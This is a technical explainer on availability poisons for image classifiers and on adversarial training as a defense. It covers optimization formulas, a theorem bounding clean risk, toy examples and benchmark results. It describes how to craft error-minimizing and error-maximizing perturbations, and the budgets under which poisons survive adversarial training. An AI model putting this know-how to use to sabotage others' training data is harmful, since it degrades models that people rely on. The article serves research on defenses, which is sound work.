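# Adversarial training against availability poisons, and the poisons that still get through

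## Availability poisons and adversarial training

Builders train an image classifier on pictures with labels such as "dog" or "truck", adjusting the model's parameters until its predictions match the labels. An availability poison is a small change to those pictures that leaves the labels correct but makes a model trained on them perform badly on ordinary new pictures. People usually don't notice the change.

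Researchers developed adversarial training to defend against images altered at test time to fool a trained model. It also restores most of the accuracy that early availability poisons take away, and several groups have since designed poisons to withstand it. Nearly all the evidence comes from image classification.

The literature has no settled name for these poisons. *Perturbation-Induced Linearization* (Liu, Chen and Zhang, 2026) treats "availability attacks", "generalization attacks", "delusive attacks" and "unlearnable examples" as names for one family. "Unlearnable example" is the data owner's term for a picture altered so that others cannot benefit from training on it.

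### The game

*Better Safe Than Sorry* (Tao, Feng and colleagues, 2021) describes poisoning as a game that starts with a clean training set of pictures $x_i$ with correct labels $y_i$. The poisoner replaces some or all of the pictures with $x_i + \delta_i$, keeping each perturbation $\delta_i$ within a fixed size limit and leaving the labels unchanged. The defender then trains a model on the resulting set. The score is the model's clean accuracy, the share of unmodified test pictures it classifies correctly.

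The size limit is called the poison budget, $\epsilon_p$. It usually caps the change to any single colour value (the $\ell_\infty$ norm), typically at 8/255. Colour values run from 0 to 255, so the poisoner can raise or lower each one by at most 8.

Written out, the poisoner wants

$$\max_{\|\delta_i\|_\infty \le \epsilon_p} \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}}\big[L(\theta(\delta), x, y)\big] \quad \text{where} \quad \theta(\delta) \in \arg\min_\theta \sum_i L(\theta, x_i+\delta_i, y_i).$$

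Here $\theta$ is the model's parameters, $\mathcal{D}$ is the distribution that ordinary pictures come from, and $L$ is the loss, which grows as the model gives less probability to the correct label. The right-hand part is standard training on the poisoned pictures, and the left-hand part is the resulting model's loss on clean ones. Nobody solves this exactly for a neural network, because each improvement to the perturbations would require differentiating through the entire training run. Practical poisons solve an easier problem instead.

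In *Adversarial Examples Make Strong Poisons* (Fowl, Chiang and colleagues, 2021), the poisoner also does not know the defender's network architecture, starting parameters or training routine. The perturbations have to work on models the poisoner has never seen, and the poisoner cannot change them after release.

Availability poisoning can be an attack or a protection, depending on who does it. Tao and colleagues consider sabotage, since companies train on data scraped from strangers. They mention an accusation, which Kaspersky Lab denied, that the antivirus firm had poisoned competitors' products. Fowl and colleagues instead consider a social media company that perturbs its users' photos before displaying them, so that scraped copies are useless for training. Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey on Unlearnable Data*, warn that the protective version could also serve anti-competitive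 ends. Terminology varies with the motive, and some papers call the data owner the "defender" and the scraper the "attacker". For simplicity, the poisoner here is whoever alters the data and the defender is whoever trains on it, regardless of which has the better cause. It is mostly unknown how well any of this works outside the laboratory. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Attacks for Good*, find little evidence beyond controlled benchmarks for protective perturbations in general.

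Availability poisons differ from targeted poisons, which aim to make a model misclassify chosen inputs without reducing its general accuracy. They also differ from backdoors, which plant a trigger pattern so that the model behaves normally unless an input contains it.

### Error-minimizing noise

Huang, Ma and colleagues (2021), in *Unlearnable Examples*, started from the observation that a model learns from an example only insofar as it gets that example wrong. If the loss on a picture is already near zero, training has almost nothing to correct. So they looked for the perturbation that makes the loss as small as possible:

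$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\min_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \epsilon_p} L\big(f'_\theta(x+\delta),\, y\big)\Big].$$

The model $f'$ is the source model, a network that the poisoner trains only to compute perturbations. Both minimizations lower the same loss, the inner one by changing the pictures and the outer one by changing the source model, and the procedure alternates between them. On CIFAR-10, a standard benchmark of small pictures in ten classes, Huang and colleagues trained the source model for 10 steps on the current perturbed pictures, then updated the perturbation of every picture, and repeated until the source model misclassified fewer than 1% of the perturbed training pictures.

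The update uses projected gradient descent (PGD), which recurs in nearly every poison and defense in this field:

$$x'_{t+1} = \Pi_{\epsilon_p}\Big(x'_t - \alpha \cdot \mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(f'(x'_t), y)\big)\Big).$$

With a budget of 8, a colour value of 120 in the original picture can end up anywhere between 112 and 128. The sign of the gradient $\nabla_x L$ shows whether raising this value would raise or lower the loss. If raising it would raise the loss, the poisoner lowers it by the step size $\alpha$, which Huang and colleagues set to a tenth of the budget, so 120 becomes 119.2. The formula uses only the sign of the gradient, so every other colour value in the picture moves by the same amount in the same step, each in the direction that would lower the loss. After ten steps in one direction, the value reaches 112. An eleventh would take it to 111.2, so the projection $\Pi_{\epsilon_p}$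 returns it to 112. Huang and colleagues took 20 such steps per round.

With standard training, a ResNet-18, a common mid-sized image network, reached 94.77% clean accuracy when trained on ordinary CIFAR-10 and 19.93% when trained on the poisoned version. Random guessing gives 10%. The source model was also a ResNet-18, but the noise worked on other architectures too, reducing a ResNet-50 to 18.89% and the older VGG-11 to 29.00%. On SVHN, a dataset of house-number photos, the ResNet-18 dropped from 96.02% to 8.22%.

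Huang and colleagues also tried adding one shared perturbation to all pictures of a class, which takes less computation. This lowered accuracy slightly further, to 16.42%, but anyone who obtains a single clean original can work out the shared perturbation and subtract it from the other pictures in that class.

The usual explanation for why a model trained on such data fails so badly on clean pictures is that the noise acts as an easy false cue. In *Availability Attacks Create Shortcuts*, Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2021) gave each perturbation the label of its picture and trained a linear model on the perturbations alone. The model fitted error-minimizing perturbations with 100% training accuracy, while the same kind of model reached 49.9% on clean CIFAR-10 pictures. A network in training can therefore get the labels right from either the content of the pictures or a faint pattern that is much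 easier to learn, and it learns the pattern, which clean test pictures don't contain. Yu and colleagues also generated random, linearly separable patterns without solving any optimization problem, and these worked about as well as the computed noise.

That is strong evidence that an easy cue suffices, but weaker evidence that every poison works this way. Zhu, Miao and colleagues (2026), in *Why Do Unlearnable Examples Work*, point out that linear classifiers trained on poisoned CIFAR-10 still get over 30% of clean test pictures right, while deep networks can fall to about 10%, so something about depth makes the damage worse. They also note that some effective poisons are not linearly separable at all. They propose that effective poisons reduce the mutual information between the features a network computes from clean pictures and those it computes from poisoned ones, with a larger reduction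 in deeper networks. Liu and colleagues take a view closer to that of Yu and colleagues. They computed perturbations using only a linear source model, in under a minute on one graphics processor, and these lowered a ResNet-18's accuracy from 92.11% to 12.77%. For error-minimizing noise, at least, the false cue seems to explain most of the damage.

### Error-maximizing noise

Fowl and colleagues did the opposite and found a stronger poison. They first trained a source model on clean data and froze its parameters $\theta^*$. Then they perturbed each training picture to make that model as wrong as possible, and kept the original label:

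$$\max_{\|\delta_i\|_\infty \le \epsilon_p} \; \sum_i L\big(F(x_i+\delta_i;\theta^*),\, y_i\big).$$

These perturbed pictures are adversarial examples, which attackers also use to fool trained models. The PGD step has the opposite sign from the earlier one. If raising the colour value of 120 would raise the loss, the poisoner now raises the value to 120.8, using the same step size, and the projection caps it at 128.

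In the class-targeted version the poisoner picks a wrong class for each right one and pushes every picture towards it:

$$\min_{\|\delta_i\|_\infty \le \epsilon_p} \; \sum_i L\big(F(x_i+\delta_i;\theta^*),\, g(y_i)\big).$$

The function $g$ shuffles the classes so that none maps to itself. On CIFAR-10, Fowl and colleagues moved each class three places along the list. As with error-minimizing noise, the PGD step lowers the loss, but here it is the loss for the wrong label $g(y_i)$. If $g$ maps "dog" to "cat", the poisoner nudges each colour value in a dog image in whichever direction makes the source model more confident that the dog is a cat, and leaves the training label as "dog".

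With 250 PGD steps and the usual budget of 8/255, the untargeted version cut a ResNet-18's accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 94.56% to 6.25%. It was much less effective on the full ImageNet, which has over a million pictures in 1,000 classes, cutting accuracy from 66.56% to 36.63%. The class-targeted version cut it to 1.45%. Fowl and colleagues suspect that untargeted perturbations drift towards a few classes when the dataset has many, and so carry too little information about the label for a network to use them.

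Three groups have measured these poisons under standard training on the same dataset and architecture. The figures are clean accuracy in percent.

| Measured by | Clean data | Error-minimizing | Error-maximizing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Huang and colleagues | 94.77 | 19.93 | – |
| Fowl and colleagues | 94.56 | 19.85 | 6.25 |
| Zhu and colleagues | 94.45 | 24.17 | 11.21 |

The ranking holds up, though the exact figures move by about five points between laboratories.

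Huang and colleagues had tried error-maximizing noise first, computed separately for each picture, and reported that it did not stop a network from learning. Liu and colleagues attributed the difference to the number of PGD steps, 20 versus 250. Ablations by Fowl and colleagues partly support this, since accuracy fell from 16.53% with 50 steps to 9.87% with 100 and 6.25% with 250. But a one-step method in the same paper lowered the ResNet-18's accuracy by eighteen points, so the step count may not fully explain the difference.

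### Robust and non-robust features

An accuracy of 6.25% on ten classes is below the roughly 10% expected from guessing, so the network has learned something systematically wrong. It classified 99.99% of the poisoned training images correctly, but only 6.16% of the clean originals of those images.

The explanation draws on Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*. They define a feature as any function $f$ that turns a picture into a number, scaled to have mean zero and unit variance. With two classes, labelled $y=+1$ and $y=-1$, a feature is useful if it correlates with the label:

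$$\mathbb{E}\big[y \cdot f(x)\big] \ge \rho > 0.$$

It is robust if the correlation survives the worst small perturbation that an adversary could apply:

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\inf_{\delta \in \Delta(x)} y \cdot f(x+\delta)\Big] \ge \gamma > 0,$$

where $\Delta(x)$ is the set of allowed perturbations. The shape of an animal's ears is presumably a robust feature. A non-robust feature is useful on ordinary pictures, but a small perturbation can cancel or reverse it, and people generally cannot see it. Standard training makes no distinction between the two kinds, since either one lowers the loss.

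Ilyas and colleagues found that non-robust features alone carry real information about an image's class. They perturbed each CIFAR-10 picture slightly until a standard model assigned it to another class, then relabelled it as that class. To a person the new dataset looks mislabelled throughout, with a picture of a dog labelled "cat", for example. Models trained on it still reached 63.3% accuracy on the original, correctly labelled test set when the new classes were random. They reached 43.7% when all pictures of a given class were relabelled as the same wrong class, even though the visible content then pointed consistently to the wrong answer.

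Not every adversarial example works by planting such features. Ilyas and colleagues acknowledge a construction by Preetum Nakkiran that does not, and *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) calls perturbations that exploit blind spots of one particular model "adversarial bugs". Fowl and colleagues borrowed the relabelling trick to settle which kind the poisons contained. They took the poisoned pictures that had produced 6.25% accuracy and changed only the labels, replacing each one with the source model's prediction for the perturbed picture. Accuracy on clean test pictures rose to 75.69% with the model's full set of class probabilities as labels, and to 78.98% with single classes.

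To check whether the source model's labels pass on its knowledge whatever pictures they go with, Fowl and colleagues had the same model label the house-number pictures of SVHN and trained a ResNet-18 on them. It reached only about 30% accuracy on CIFAR-10. Most of the recovery must therefore come from the perturbed pictures themselves, though training on the relabelled poisons still gives accuracy about sixteen points lower than training on clean data.

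The poison thus teaches the network to associate real features with the wrong class. A network trained on images of dogs that are perturbed towards "cat" but labelled "dog" learns to associate cat-like non-robust patterns with "dog", and then classifies clean cats as dogs. Fowl and colleagues saw this with class-targeted poisons, where the trained network confused the pairs of classes that the poisoner had chosen. The poison's effect also depends on the source model. When they computed the perturbations on an adversarially trained network, which relies much less on non-robust features, a ResNet-18 trained on the poisoned data still reached 81.79% accuracy.

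Relabelling is no help to a real defender, who would need the source model and hence the clean data.

### Poisoning only part of the data

The drastic figures above are all for training sets that the poisoner fully controls. When Huang and colleagues poisoned 80% of CIFAR-10, accuracy was 86.85%, compared with 84.30% from training on the clean 20% alone. Fowl and colleagues found a similar result with error-maximizing noise. Accuracy was 85.34% with 90% of the data poisoned and 82.30% with only the clean 10%. In both cases the poisoned images added little, but they did not spoil what the model learned from the clean ones.

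A saboteur who controls a modest share of a scraped dataset will therefore achieve little with these two poisons. They may still satisfy a data owner who only wants to stop models from learning from their own data. When Huang and colleagues perturbed only the bird pictures, the model failed on birds and did about as well as before on the other classes. In a face-recognition test, they perturbed the photos of 50 people out of 10,575. The trained system recognized those 50 people in clean photos 16% of the time, compared with 86% for everyone else. Fowl and colleagues reduced the 16% to 8% with class-targeted noise.

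### Adversarial training

Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, gave adversarial training its now standard form:

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \epsilon_t} L(\theta, x+\delta, y)\Big].$$

This is the objective for error-minimizing noise with the inner minimum replaced by a maximum. For each training picture, the defender looks within a radius $\epsilon_t$, the training budget, for the perturbation that most increases the current model's loss, then updates the model to classify the perturbed picture correctly.

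In practice the defender can only approximate the inner maximum, and does so with PGD. On CIFAR-10, Mądry and colleagues started from a random point near each picture and took 7 steps of 2/255 to increase the loss, staying within 8/255 of the picture. They then updated the model on the perturbed batch as usual. Each time a picture came up again, they computed a new perturbation against the current model.

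Adversarial training resembles training on error-maximizing poisons, since in both cases the model sees adversarial examples with their correct labels. But a poisoned picture carries one fixed perturbation, which the model can memorize as a cue, whereas adversarial training keeps changing the perturbation to whatever currently fools the model. The model therefore has to classify correctly across the whole neighbourhood of each picture. A feature that a perturbation of size $\epsilon_t$ can reverse does not help with this, so the model learns to rely on it less.

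Adversarial training lowers clean accuracy even when nobody has poisoned the data. A wide network reached 95.2% clean accuracy under standard training and 87.3% under adversarial training. Adversarial training did give the network some robust accuracy, meaning accuracy on test pictures that an attacker perturbs after training. Its robust accuracy was 45.8% against a 20-step PGD attack of size 8/255.

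When the training data may contain poison, the poisoner's and defender's budgets measure distance from different points. The poisoner moves each picture by at most $\epsilon_p$ from its clean original. The defender never sees the original, so they search within $\epsilon_t$ of the poisoned copy, usually without knowing $\epsilon_p$.

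## The theorem that bounds the damage

Fowl and colleagues noticed that, for a network trained on their poisons, the clean training pictures are adversarial examples, a small step away from pictures that the network classifies correctly. If the defender's search region contains the clean original, a network that does well throughout the region also does well on the original.

Tao and colleagues made this into a theorem. Write $f$ for a classifier. Its risk on a distribution $\mathcal{D}$ is its average loss there:

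$$R(f,\mathcal{D}) = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}}\big[L(f(x),y)\big].$$

Its adversarial risk at radius $\epsilon$ is its average loss after an adversary has moved every picture to the worst point within distance $\epsilon$:

$$R_\epsilon(f,\mathcal{D}) = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|\le\epsilon} L(f(x+\delta),y)\Big].$$

Now let a poisoner move every example in $\mathcal{D}$ by at most $\epsilon$, leaving the labels alone, and call the result $\hat{\mathcal{D}}$. Theorem 1 of Tao and colleagues is that every classifier $f$ satisfies

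$$R(f,\mathcal{D}) \le R_\epsilon(f,\hat{\mathcal{D}}).$$

The left side is the clean risk, which the defender cares about but cannot measure. The right side is what adversarial training on the poisoned data minimizes, so training lowers an upper bound on the clean risk. The inequality holds for any data distribution and any way of computing the perturbations. It also covers a poisoner who alters only some of the images, since a perturbation can be zero.

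### Moving one distribution onto another

Tao and colleagues use the $\infty$-Wasserstein distance to express the condition that every example moves by at most $\epsilon$. A distribution is like sand spread over all possible images, with more sand where images are more likely. A plan for turning one distribution into another specifies where each grain moves. The ordinary Wasserstein distance is the average distance the sand moves under the plan that minimizes that average. The $\infty$-Wasserstein distance is instead the maximum distance any grain moves, under the plan that minimizes that maximum. Two distributions are therefore within $\epsilon$ of each other if some plan turns one into the other without moving any grain further than $\epsilon$.

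Tao and colleagues also set the distance between examples with different labels to infinity, so probability mass labelled "dog" has to keep that label. The $\infty$-Wasserstein ball of radius $\epsilon$ around $\mathcal{D}$ is then the set of all distributions that a poisoner with budget $\epsilon$ can produce.

An average would be the wrong measure here, because a poisoner with an average budget of 8/255 could leave nine out of ten pictures untouched and change the tenth by 80/255, which people would notice.

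### The proof

Take one clean picture $x$ with label $y$, and its poisoned copy $\hat{x} = x + \delta$, where $\|\delta\| \le \epsilon$. An adversary who starts from $\hat{x}$ may add any perturbation $\eta$ of size up to $\epsilon$. One option is $\eta = -\delta$, which has the same size as $\delta$ and leads straight back to $x$. The worst option is at least as bad as this one:

$$\max_{\|\eta\|\le\epsilon} L(f(\hat{x}+\eta),y) \;\ge\; L(f(\hat{x}-\delta),y) \;=\; L(f(x),y).$$

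Averaging both sides over all examples gives the theorem. The defender doesn't need to know $\delta$, because the maximum ranges over every step of that size.

Tao and colleagues give the same argument in terms of distributions. The $\infty$-Wasserstein distance is symmetric, so if the poisoned distribution lies in the ball around the clean one, the clean one lies in the ball around the poisoned one. The clean risk therefore cannot exceed the worst risk in that ball, which equals the adversarial risk. They take this equality from earlier work, and *Learning Adversarially Robust Representations via Worst-Case Mutual Information Maximization* (2020) proves it. Moving every picture to its worst point produces a distribution inside the ball, so the worst risk there is at least the adversarial risk. It cannot be larger, because every distribution in the ball can be reached by moving each picture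 at most $\epsilon$. *Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2024) has a more general version.

The equality also shows that nobody who knows only the poisoned data and $\epsilon$ can tighten the bound for a given classifier, because the clean data could have been any distribution in the ball, including the one on which the classifier does worst.

### Six points on a line

Suppose each picture is a single number. The left class has clean examples at 3.6, 3.8 and 4, and the right class has them at 7, 9 and 10. A classifier is a threshold that assigns everything below it to the left class. Any threshold between 4 and 7 classifies all six points correctly.

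The poisoner has a budget of 1 and subtracts 1 from every point. The left class moves to 2.6, 2.8 and 3, and the right class to 6, 8 and 9. Every threshold between 3 and 6 fits the poisoned data perfectly, so they all have the same standard training error. The table counts errors out of six. "Worst case" means that an adversary may first move each poisoned point by the stated distance.

| Threshold | Poisoned points as given | Worst case within 0.3 | Worst case within 1 | Clean points |
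|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3.5 | 0 | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| 4.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 5.5 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

A threshold of 3.5 misclassifies the whole left class once the poison is gone, which is no better than guessing. The worst-case error within radius 1 includes these mistakes, because the adversary can move the points at 2.6, 2.8 and 3 back to their original positions. At 5.5, the bound overestimates the clean error. The adversary can push the point at 6 down to 5, but its clean original at 7 is classified correctly. Adversarial training with radius 1 would choose a threshold between 4 and 5, where the bound is zero, so the clean error must also be zero.

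### When the bound applies

The training budget $\epsilon_t$ has to be at least the poison budget $\epsilon_p$. Otherwise the step $-\delta$ back to the clean picture may be longer than $\epsilon_t$, and the proof fails. In the example, a defender who searches only within 0.3 finds no errors at any of the three thresholds, so they get no warning about 3.5.

Zhu, Yu and Gao (2023) prove in *Detection and Defense of Unlearnable Examples* that if the poison budget $\epsilon_p$ is more than four times the defender's training budget $\epsilon_t$, some poisons keep the training set linearly separable even after the defender perturbs it, so the false cue survives adversarial training. For example, if the defender trains at 2/255, such poisons exist at any budget above 8/255.

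Tao and colleagues point out that a training budget that is too large keeps the bound valid but makes it looser. The defender usually has to guess $\epsilon_p$, and the theorem is a reason to guess high.

The defender and the poisoner must also measure distance the same way. The theorem holds for any metric, but a defender who trains in the $\ell_2$ norm (ordinary straight-line distance) may not be protected against a poison bounded in $\ell_\infty$. If the poisoner changes each of the 3,072 colour values in a CIFAR-10 picture by 8/255, the perturbation's $\ell_2$ length is $8/255 \times \sqrt{3072} \approx 1.74$, well above the $\ell_2$ budget of 0.5 that Tao and colleagues used in several experiments. Conversely, a defender who trains in $\ell_\infty$ may not be protected against an $\ell_2$ poison of length 0.5, which could change a single colour value by about 127 steps out of 255.

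Tao and colleagues found a case in which the shape of the perturbation region decided the outcome. Each picture in the MNIST-CIFAR dataset has a handwritten digit in one half and a vehicle in the other. Zeros always come with cars and ones with trucks, so a network can learn the digits and ignore the vehicles. The digit can be treated as a very large perturbation of an ordinary vehicle picture. The dataset's creators had tried adversarial training with an $\ell_\infty$ radius of 0.3 over the whole picture, without success. When the digits were random at test time, a VGG-16 trained that way scored 51.6%, about the same as guessing. Tao and colleagues instead let the adversary change the digit half freely but not the vehicle half, and the VGG-16 scored 91.2%. Their method depended on knowing where the false cue was, which a defender training on scraped photos generally doesn't know.

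The theorem also concerns the exact worst case, which PGD and faster searches only approximate. The loss that the defender observes can therefore be lower than the true adversarial risk, and even lower than the clean risk. Training with a weak search can fail badly. In *Catastrophic Overfitting, Entropy Gap and Participation Ratio* (2025), a network trained on CIFAR-10 at a radius of 16/255 with RS-FGSM, which takes only one gradient step, had 69.20% clean accuracy but 0.00% robust accuracy against AutoAttack, a standard combination of strong attacks. Searches with several steps are less prone to this failure. Tao and colleagues suggest certified training, which gives provable guarantees, as a possible replacement for PGD.

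Finally, Tao and colleagues assume that the defender shuffles the training examples. If the defender treats them as a sequence, the poisoner might exploit their order, and the theorem doesn't cover that case.

### From training pictures to test pictures

The theorem is about distributions, but a defender has a finite training set. The proof works one example at a time, so it also applies to the clean training set $\mathcal{D}_n$ and its poisoned version $\hat{\mathcal{D}}_n$, giving $R(f,\mathcal{D}_n) \le R_\epsilon(f,\hat{\mathcal{D}}_n)$. This bounds the loss on the clean originals of the training images, but not on new images.

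*Stable Unlearnable Example* (2023) has a theorem for this finite version, and it concludes that adversarial training will recover test accuracy and make data protection infeasible whenever the training radius is at least the poison radius. The inequality alone doesn't support that conclusion. For test data one needs a further term:

$$R(f,\mathcal{D}) \;\le\; R_\epsilon(f,\hat{\mathcal{D}}_n) \;+\; \big[R(f,\mathcal{D}) - R(f,\mathcal{D}_n)\big].$$

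The bracket is the generalization gap, which is how much worse the classifier does on new pictures than on clean versions of its training pictures. A network with enough parameters could memorize the neighbourhood of every training picture and still do poorly on new ones. The poisoner has some influence over this gap because the poison affects which classifier training produces. Tao and colleagues acknowledge that their defense relies on generalization, "just like most ML algorithms", and leave a bound on the generalization error to future work.

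The gap hardly matters for error-maximizing poisons under standard training. The ResNet-18 that Fowl and colleagues trained on their poison did about as badly on the clean training originals as on the test pictures, so nearly all the damage appeared on data that the theorem covers. That is good reason to expect adversarial training to work well against their poison. A poison that instead harmed generalization could lower test accuracy without violating the theorem.

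Adversarial training normally minimizes cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the correct label, so the theorem bounds cross-entropy directly and accuracy only indirectly. If a model misclassifies a picture, it gives the correct label a probability of at most one half, and its loss on that picture is at least $\ln 2 \approx 0.69$. The share of clean pictures it gets wrong is therefore at most the average adversarial loss divided by 0.69. An average adversarial loss of 0.35 guarantees that the model gets at least about half of the clean pictures right, but there is no guarantee once the loss exceeds 0.69.

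### How far the poisoner can raise the bound

The upper bound on clean risk depends on the poisoned data, so the poisoner can raise it. The bound is loose even without poisoning. A defender who knew only that Mądry and colleagues' wide network had 45.8% robust accuracy could conclude only that its clean accuracy was at least 45.8%, which is little more than half its actual clean accuracy.

The six clean points are again at 3.6, 3.8 and 4 for the left class and 7, 9 and 10 for the right. This time the poisoner moves 4 up to 5 and 7 down to 6, and leaves the others unchanged. An adversary with radius 1 can now push the left point from 5 to 6 and the right point from 6 to 5, so every threshold has at least one worst-case error. A threshold of 7.5 has exactly one, so adversarial training could choose it, but it misclassifies the clean point at 7. On clean data, adversarial training with the same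 radius could have chosen 5.5, which makes no errors with or without the adversary.

How bad can this get? The triangle inequality gives a ceiling. The following is a derivation made here from Theorem 1, not a result taken from a paper. Let $\hat{f}$ be the ideal adversarially trained model, the one with the lowest possible adversarial risk on the poisoned distribution at radius $\epsilon$, and let $g$ be any other model that the defender could have trained. Then

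$$R(\hat{f},\mathcal{D}) \;\le\; R_\epsilon(\hat{f},\hat{\mathcal{D}}) \;\le\; R_\epsilon(g,\hat{\mathcal{D}}) \;\le\; R_{2\epsilon}(g,\mathcal{D}).$$

The leftmost inequality is Theorem 1. The middle one holds because $\hat{f}$ has the lowest adversarial risk on the poisoned data, so $g$ cannot beat it. For the rightmost one, consider a point that the adversary can reach from the poisoned picture. It has the form $x + \delta + \eta$, with $\delta$ from the poisoner and $\eta$ from the adversary, each of size at most $\epsilon$. It is therefore at most $2\epsilon$ from $x$, and an adversary who starts from the clean picture with a radius of $2\epsilon$ can reach it too. Since this is true for every $g$, it is true for the best one:

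$$R(\hat{f},\mathcal{D}) \;\le\; \min_g R_{2\epsilon}(g,\mathcal{D}).$$

The bound does not depend on the poison. The ideal defender's clean risk is at most the lowest adversarial risk achievable on clean data at twice the radius. When the training budget $\epsilon_t$ is larger than the poison budget $\epsilon_p$, the radius becomes $\epsilon_p + \epsilon_t$, so training with a larger budget than necessary raises the bound. *Can Adversarial Training Be Manipulated By Non-Robust Features?* (Tao, Feng and colleagues, 2022) uses a similar argument to prove that training at $2\epsilon$ on poisoned data preserves robustness at $\epsilon$.

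In the six-point example, the poisoner reaches the ceiling. With a radius of 2, an adversary can push the clean point at 4 up to 6 and the one at 7 down to 5, so every threshold makes at least one worst-case error. A threshold of 6.5 makes only one, so the ceiling is one error in six. The threshold of 7.5 makes exactly one error on the clean points.

For CIFAR-10 with both budgets at 8/255, the bound depends on robust accuracy at 16/255. *Catastrophic Overfitting, Entropy Gap and Participation Ratio* reports that the best of four one-step training methods gave a wide network 25.89% robust accuracy against AutoAttack at that radius, and 58.43% clean accuracy. If that were the best achievable robust accuracy, the bound would allow a poison to lower the ideal defender's clean accuracy to about 26%, from the 80-odd percent that adversarial training normally gives on clean data. Stronger training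 methods may achieve higher robust accuracy at 16/255, which would reduce the maximum damage. But AutoAttack may miss some successful perturbations, so this network's true robust accuracy could be below 25.89%.

It would be hard for a real poison to get near that ceiling. It would have to hurt every good classifier about as much as a 16/255 attack does, and the classifier that came out best would also have to fail on the clean originals, not just elsewhere in the search region. With both budgets at 8/255, the poison in *Is Adversarial Training Really a Silver Bullet for Mitigating Data Poisoning?* (Wen, Zhao and colleagues, 2023) lowered an adversarially trained model's accuracy by 13.31%, a substantial loss but far below the ceiling.

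## How the defense works, and how much accuracy it recovers

Theorem 1 bounds the damage only loosely, and it doesn't show what adversarial training changes in the model. Tao and colleagues worked out a small example in which simple arithmetic gives the exact accuracy with and without the defense. They and other groups also measured the recovery on real images and found it far better than the theorem guarantees.

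### One strong feature and many weak ones

In the example, a "picture" is a list of $d+1$ numbers with a label $y$ of $+1$ or $-1$, each equally likely. Every number is the label times a fixed mean, plus random noise from a bell curve with standard deviation $\sigma$. The first number has mean 1 and the other $d$ numbers all have the same small mean $\eta$:

$$x \sim \mathcal{N}(y\mu,\, \sigma^2 I), \qquad \mu = (1, \eta, \dots, \eta).$$

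The first number is a robust feature, because a small perturbation cannot reverse its link to the label. The others are non-robust.

With $\sigma = 1$, $\eta = 0.01$ and $d = 30{,}000$, a classifier that uses only the strong feature is right 84.1% of the time. One that uses a single weak feature is right 50.4% of the time. Using all 30,000 weak features raises this to 95.8%, because their noise averages out.

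A linear classifier multiplies each number by a weight $w_i$, adds up the results and predicts the sign of the total. For an example with label $+1$, the total follows a bell curve with mean $w \cdot \mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma\|w\|$, so the accuracy is

$$\Phi\!\left(\frac{w \cdot \mu}{\sigma \|w\|}\right),$$

where $\Phi(z)$ is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below $z$. The best weights are the means themselves. With those, $w \cdot \mu = 1 + d\eta^2 = 4$ and $\|w\| = 2$, and the accuracy is $\Phi(2)$, or 97.7%.

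A poisoner with a budget of $2\eta = 0.02$ can move every weak feature against the label, changing its mean from $0.01$ to $-0.01$. This shift is a fiftieth of the noise already in each feature. Standard training on the poisoned data finds the weights $(1, -0.01, \dots, -0.01)$, which again classify 97.7% of that data correctly, so the accuracy there doesn't reveal the attack. On clean data, the strong feature still adds 1 to the average total, but the weak features now subtract 3, giving an average of $-2$. The standard deviation is still 2, so the accuracy is $\Phi(-1)$, or 15.9%.

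This is the counterpart of an error-maximizing poison, which gives pictures of dogs the non-robust features of cats.

### The shrinkage rule

Against a linear classifier, the worst perturbation within a training budget $\epsilon_t$ is easy to find. The adversary moves every number by the full $\epsilon_t$, down where the weight is positive and up where it is negative. This lowers the total for a $+1$ example by $\epsilon_t \sum_i |w_i|$. If $m_i$ is the mean of feature $i$ in the data that the defender trains on, the accuracy under the worst perturbation is

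$$\Phi\!\left(\frac{\sum_i \left(w_i m_i - \epsilon_t |w_i|\right)}{\sigma\|w\|}\right).$$

Consider a feature with a positive mean. Giving it a positive weight adds $w_i(m_i - \epsilon_t)$ to the top of the fraction. If $\epsilon_t$ is larger than the mean, this is negative, and the defender does best to ignore the feature. If $\epsilon_t$ is smaller, the defender faces the same problem as in standard training, except that the feature's mean is $m_i - \epsilon_t$. Negative means work the same way with the signs swapped. The best linear robust classifier therefore weights each feature by its mean after shrinking it towards zero by $\epsilon_t$:

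$$S_{\epsilon_t}(m) = \begin{cases} m - \epsilon_t & \text{if } m > \epsilon_t, \\ 0 & \text{if } |m| \le \epsilon_t, \\ m + \epsilon_t & \text{if } m < -\epsilon_t. \end{cases}$$

Tao and colleagues derived the weights for their particular poisons. Dobriban, Hassani and colleagues (2020), in *Provable tradeoffs in adversarially robust classification*, proved the rule for any set of means. The rule also holds when one class is more common than the other: the weights stay the same and only the cut-off between the classes moves. The general result covers only linear classifiers, so it does not cover neural networks.

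With a training budget of 0.02, the reversed weak features have means of $-0.01$ and get a weight of zero. The classifier uses only the strong feature and reaches 84.1% accuracy on clean data, however many weak features the poisoner controls. It gets 83.6% of the poisoned data right under the worst perturbation, so Theorem 1 guarantees at least 83.6% on clean data, which is close to the actual accuracy.

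The defender does not get back to 97.7% because they can't always tell which label a weak feature points to. They see a weak mean of $-0.01$ and know that the poisoner may have moved it by up to 0.02, so the clean mean could be anywhere from $-0.03$ to $0.01$. Shrinking by 0.02 picks the value in that range closest to zero, which treats every feature as being as uninformative as the data allow.

The same caution lowers accuracy when there is no poison, because a clean mean of 0.01 also shrinks to zero. The table gives accuracy on clean data, in percent, for $d = 30{,}000$. The last row is for a poisoner who moves the weak features the other way, towards the label.

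| Training data | Mean of each weak feature | Standard training | Adversarial training at 0.02 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 0.01 | 97.7 | 84.1 |
| Weak features reversed | −0.01 | 15.9 | 84.1 |
| Weak features strengthened | 0.03 | 97.1 | 97.7 |

In this model, adversarial training does exactly as well on reversed data as on clean data. The right baseline for recovery is the accuracy of adversarial training on clean data, since the defense cannot match the accuracy of standard training on clean data.

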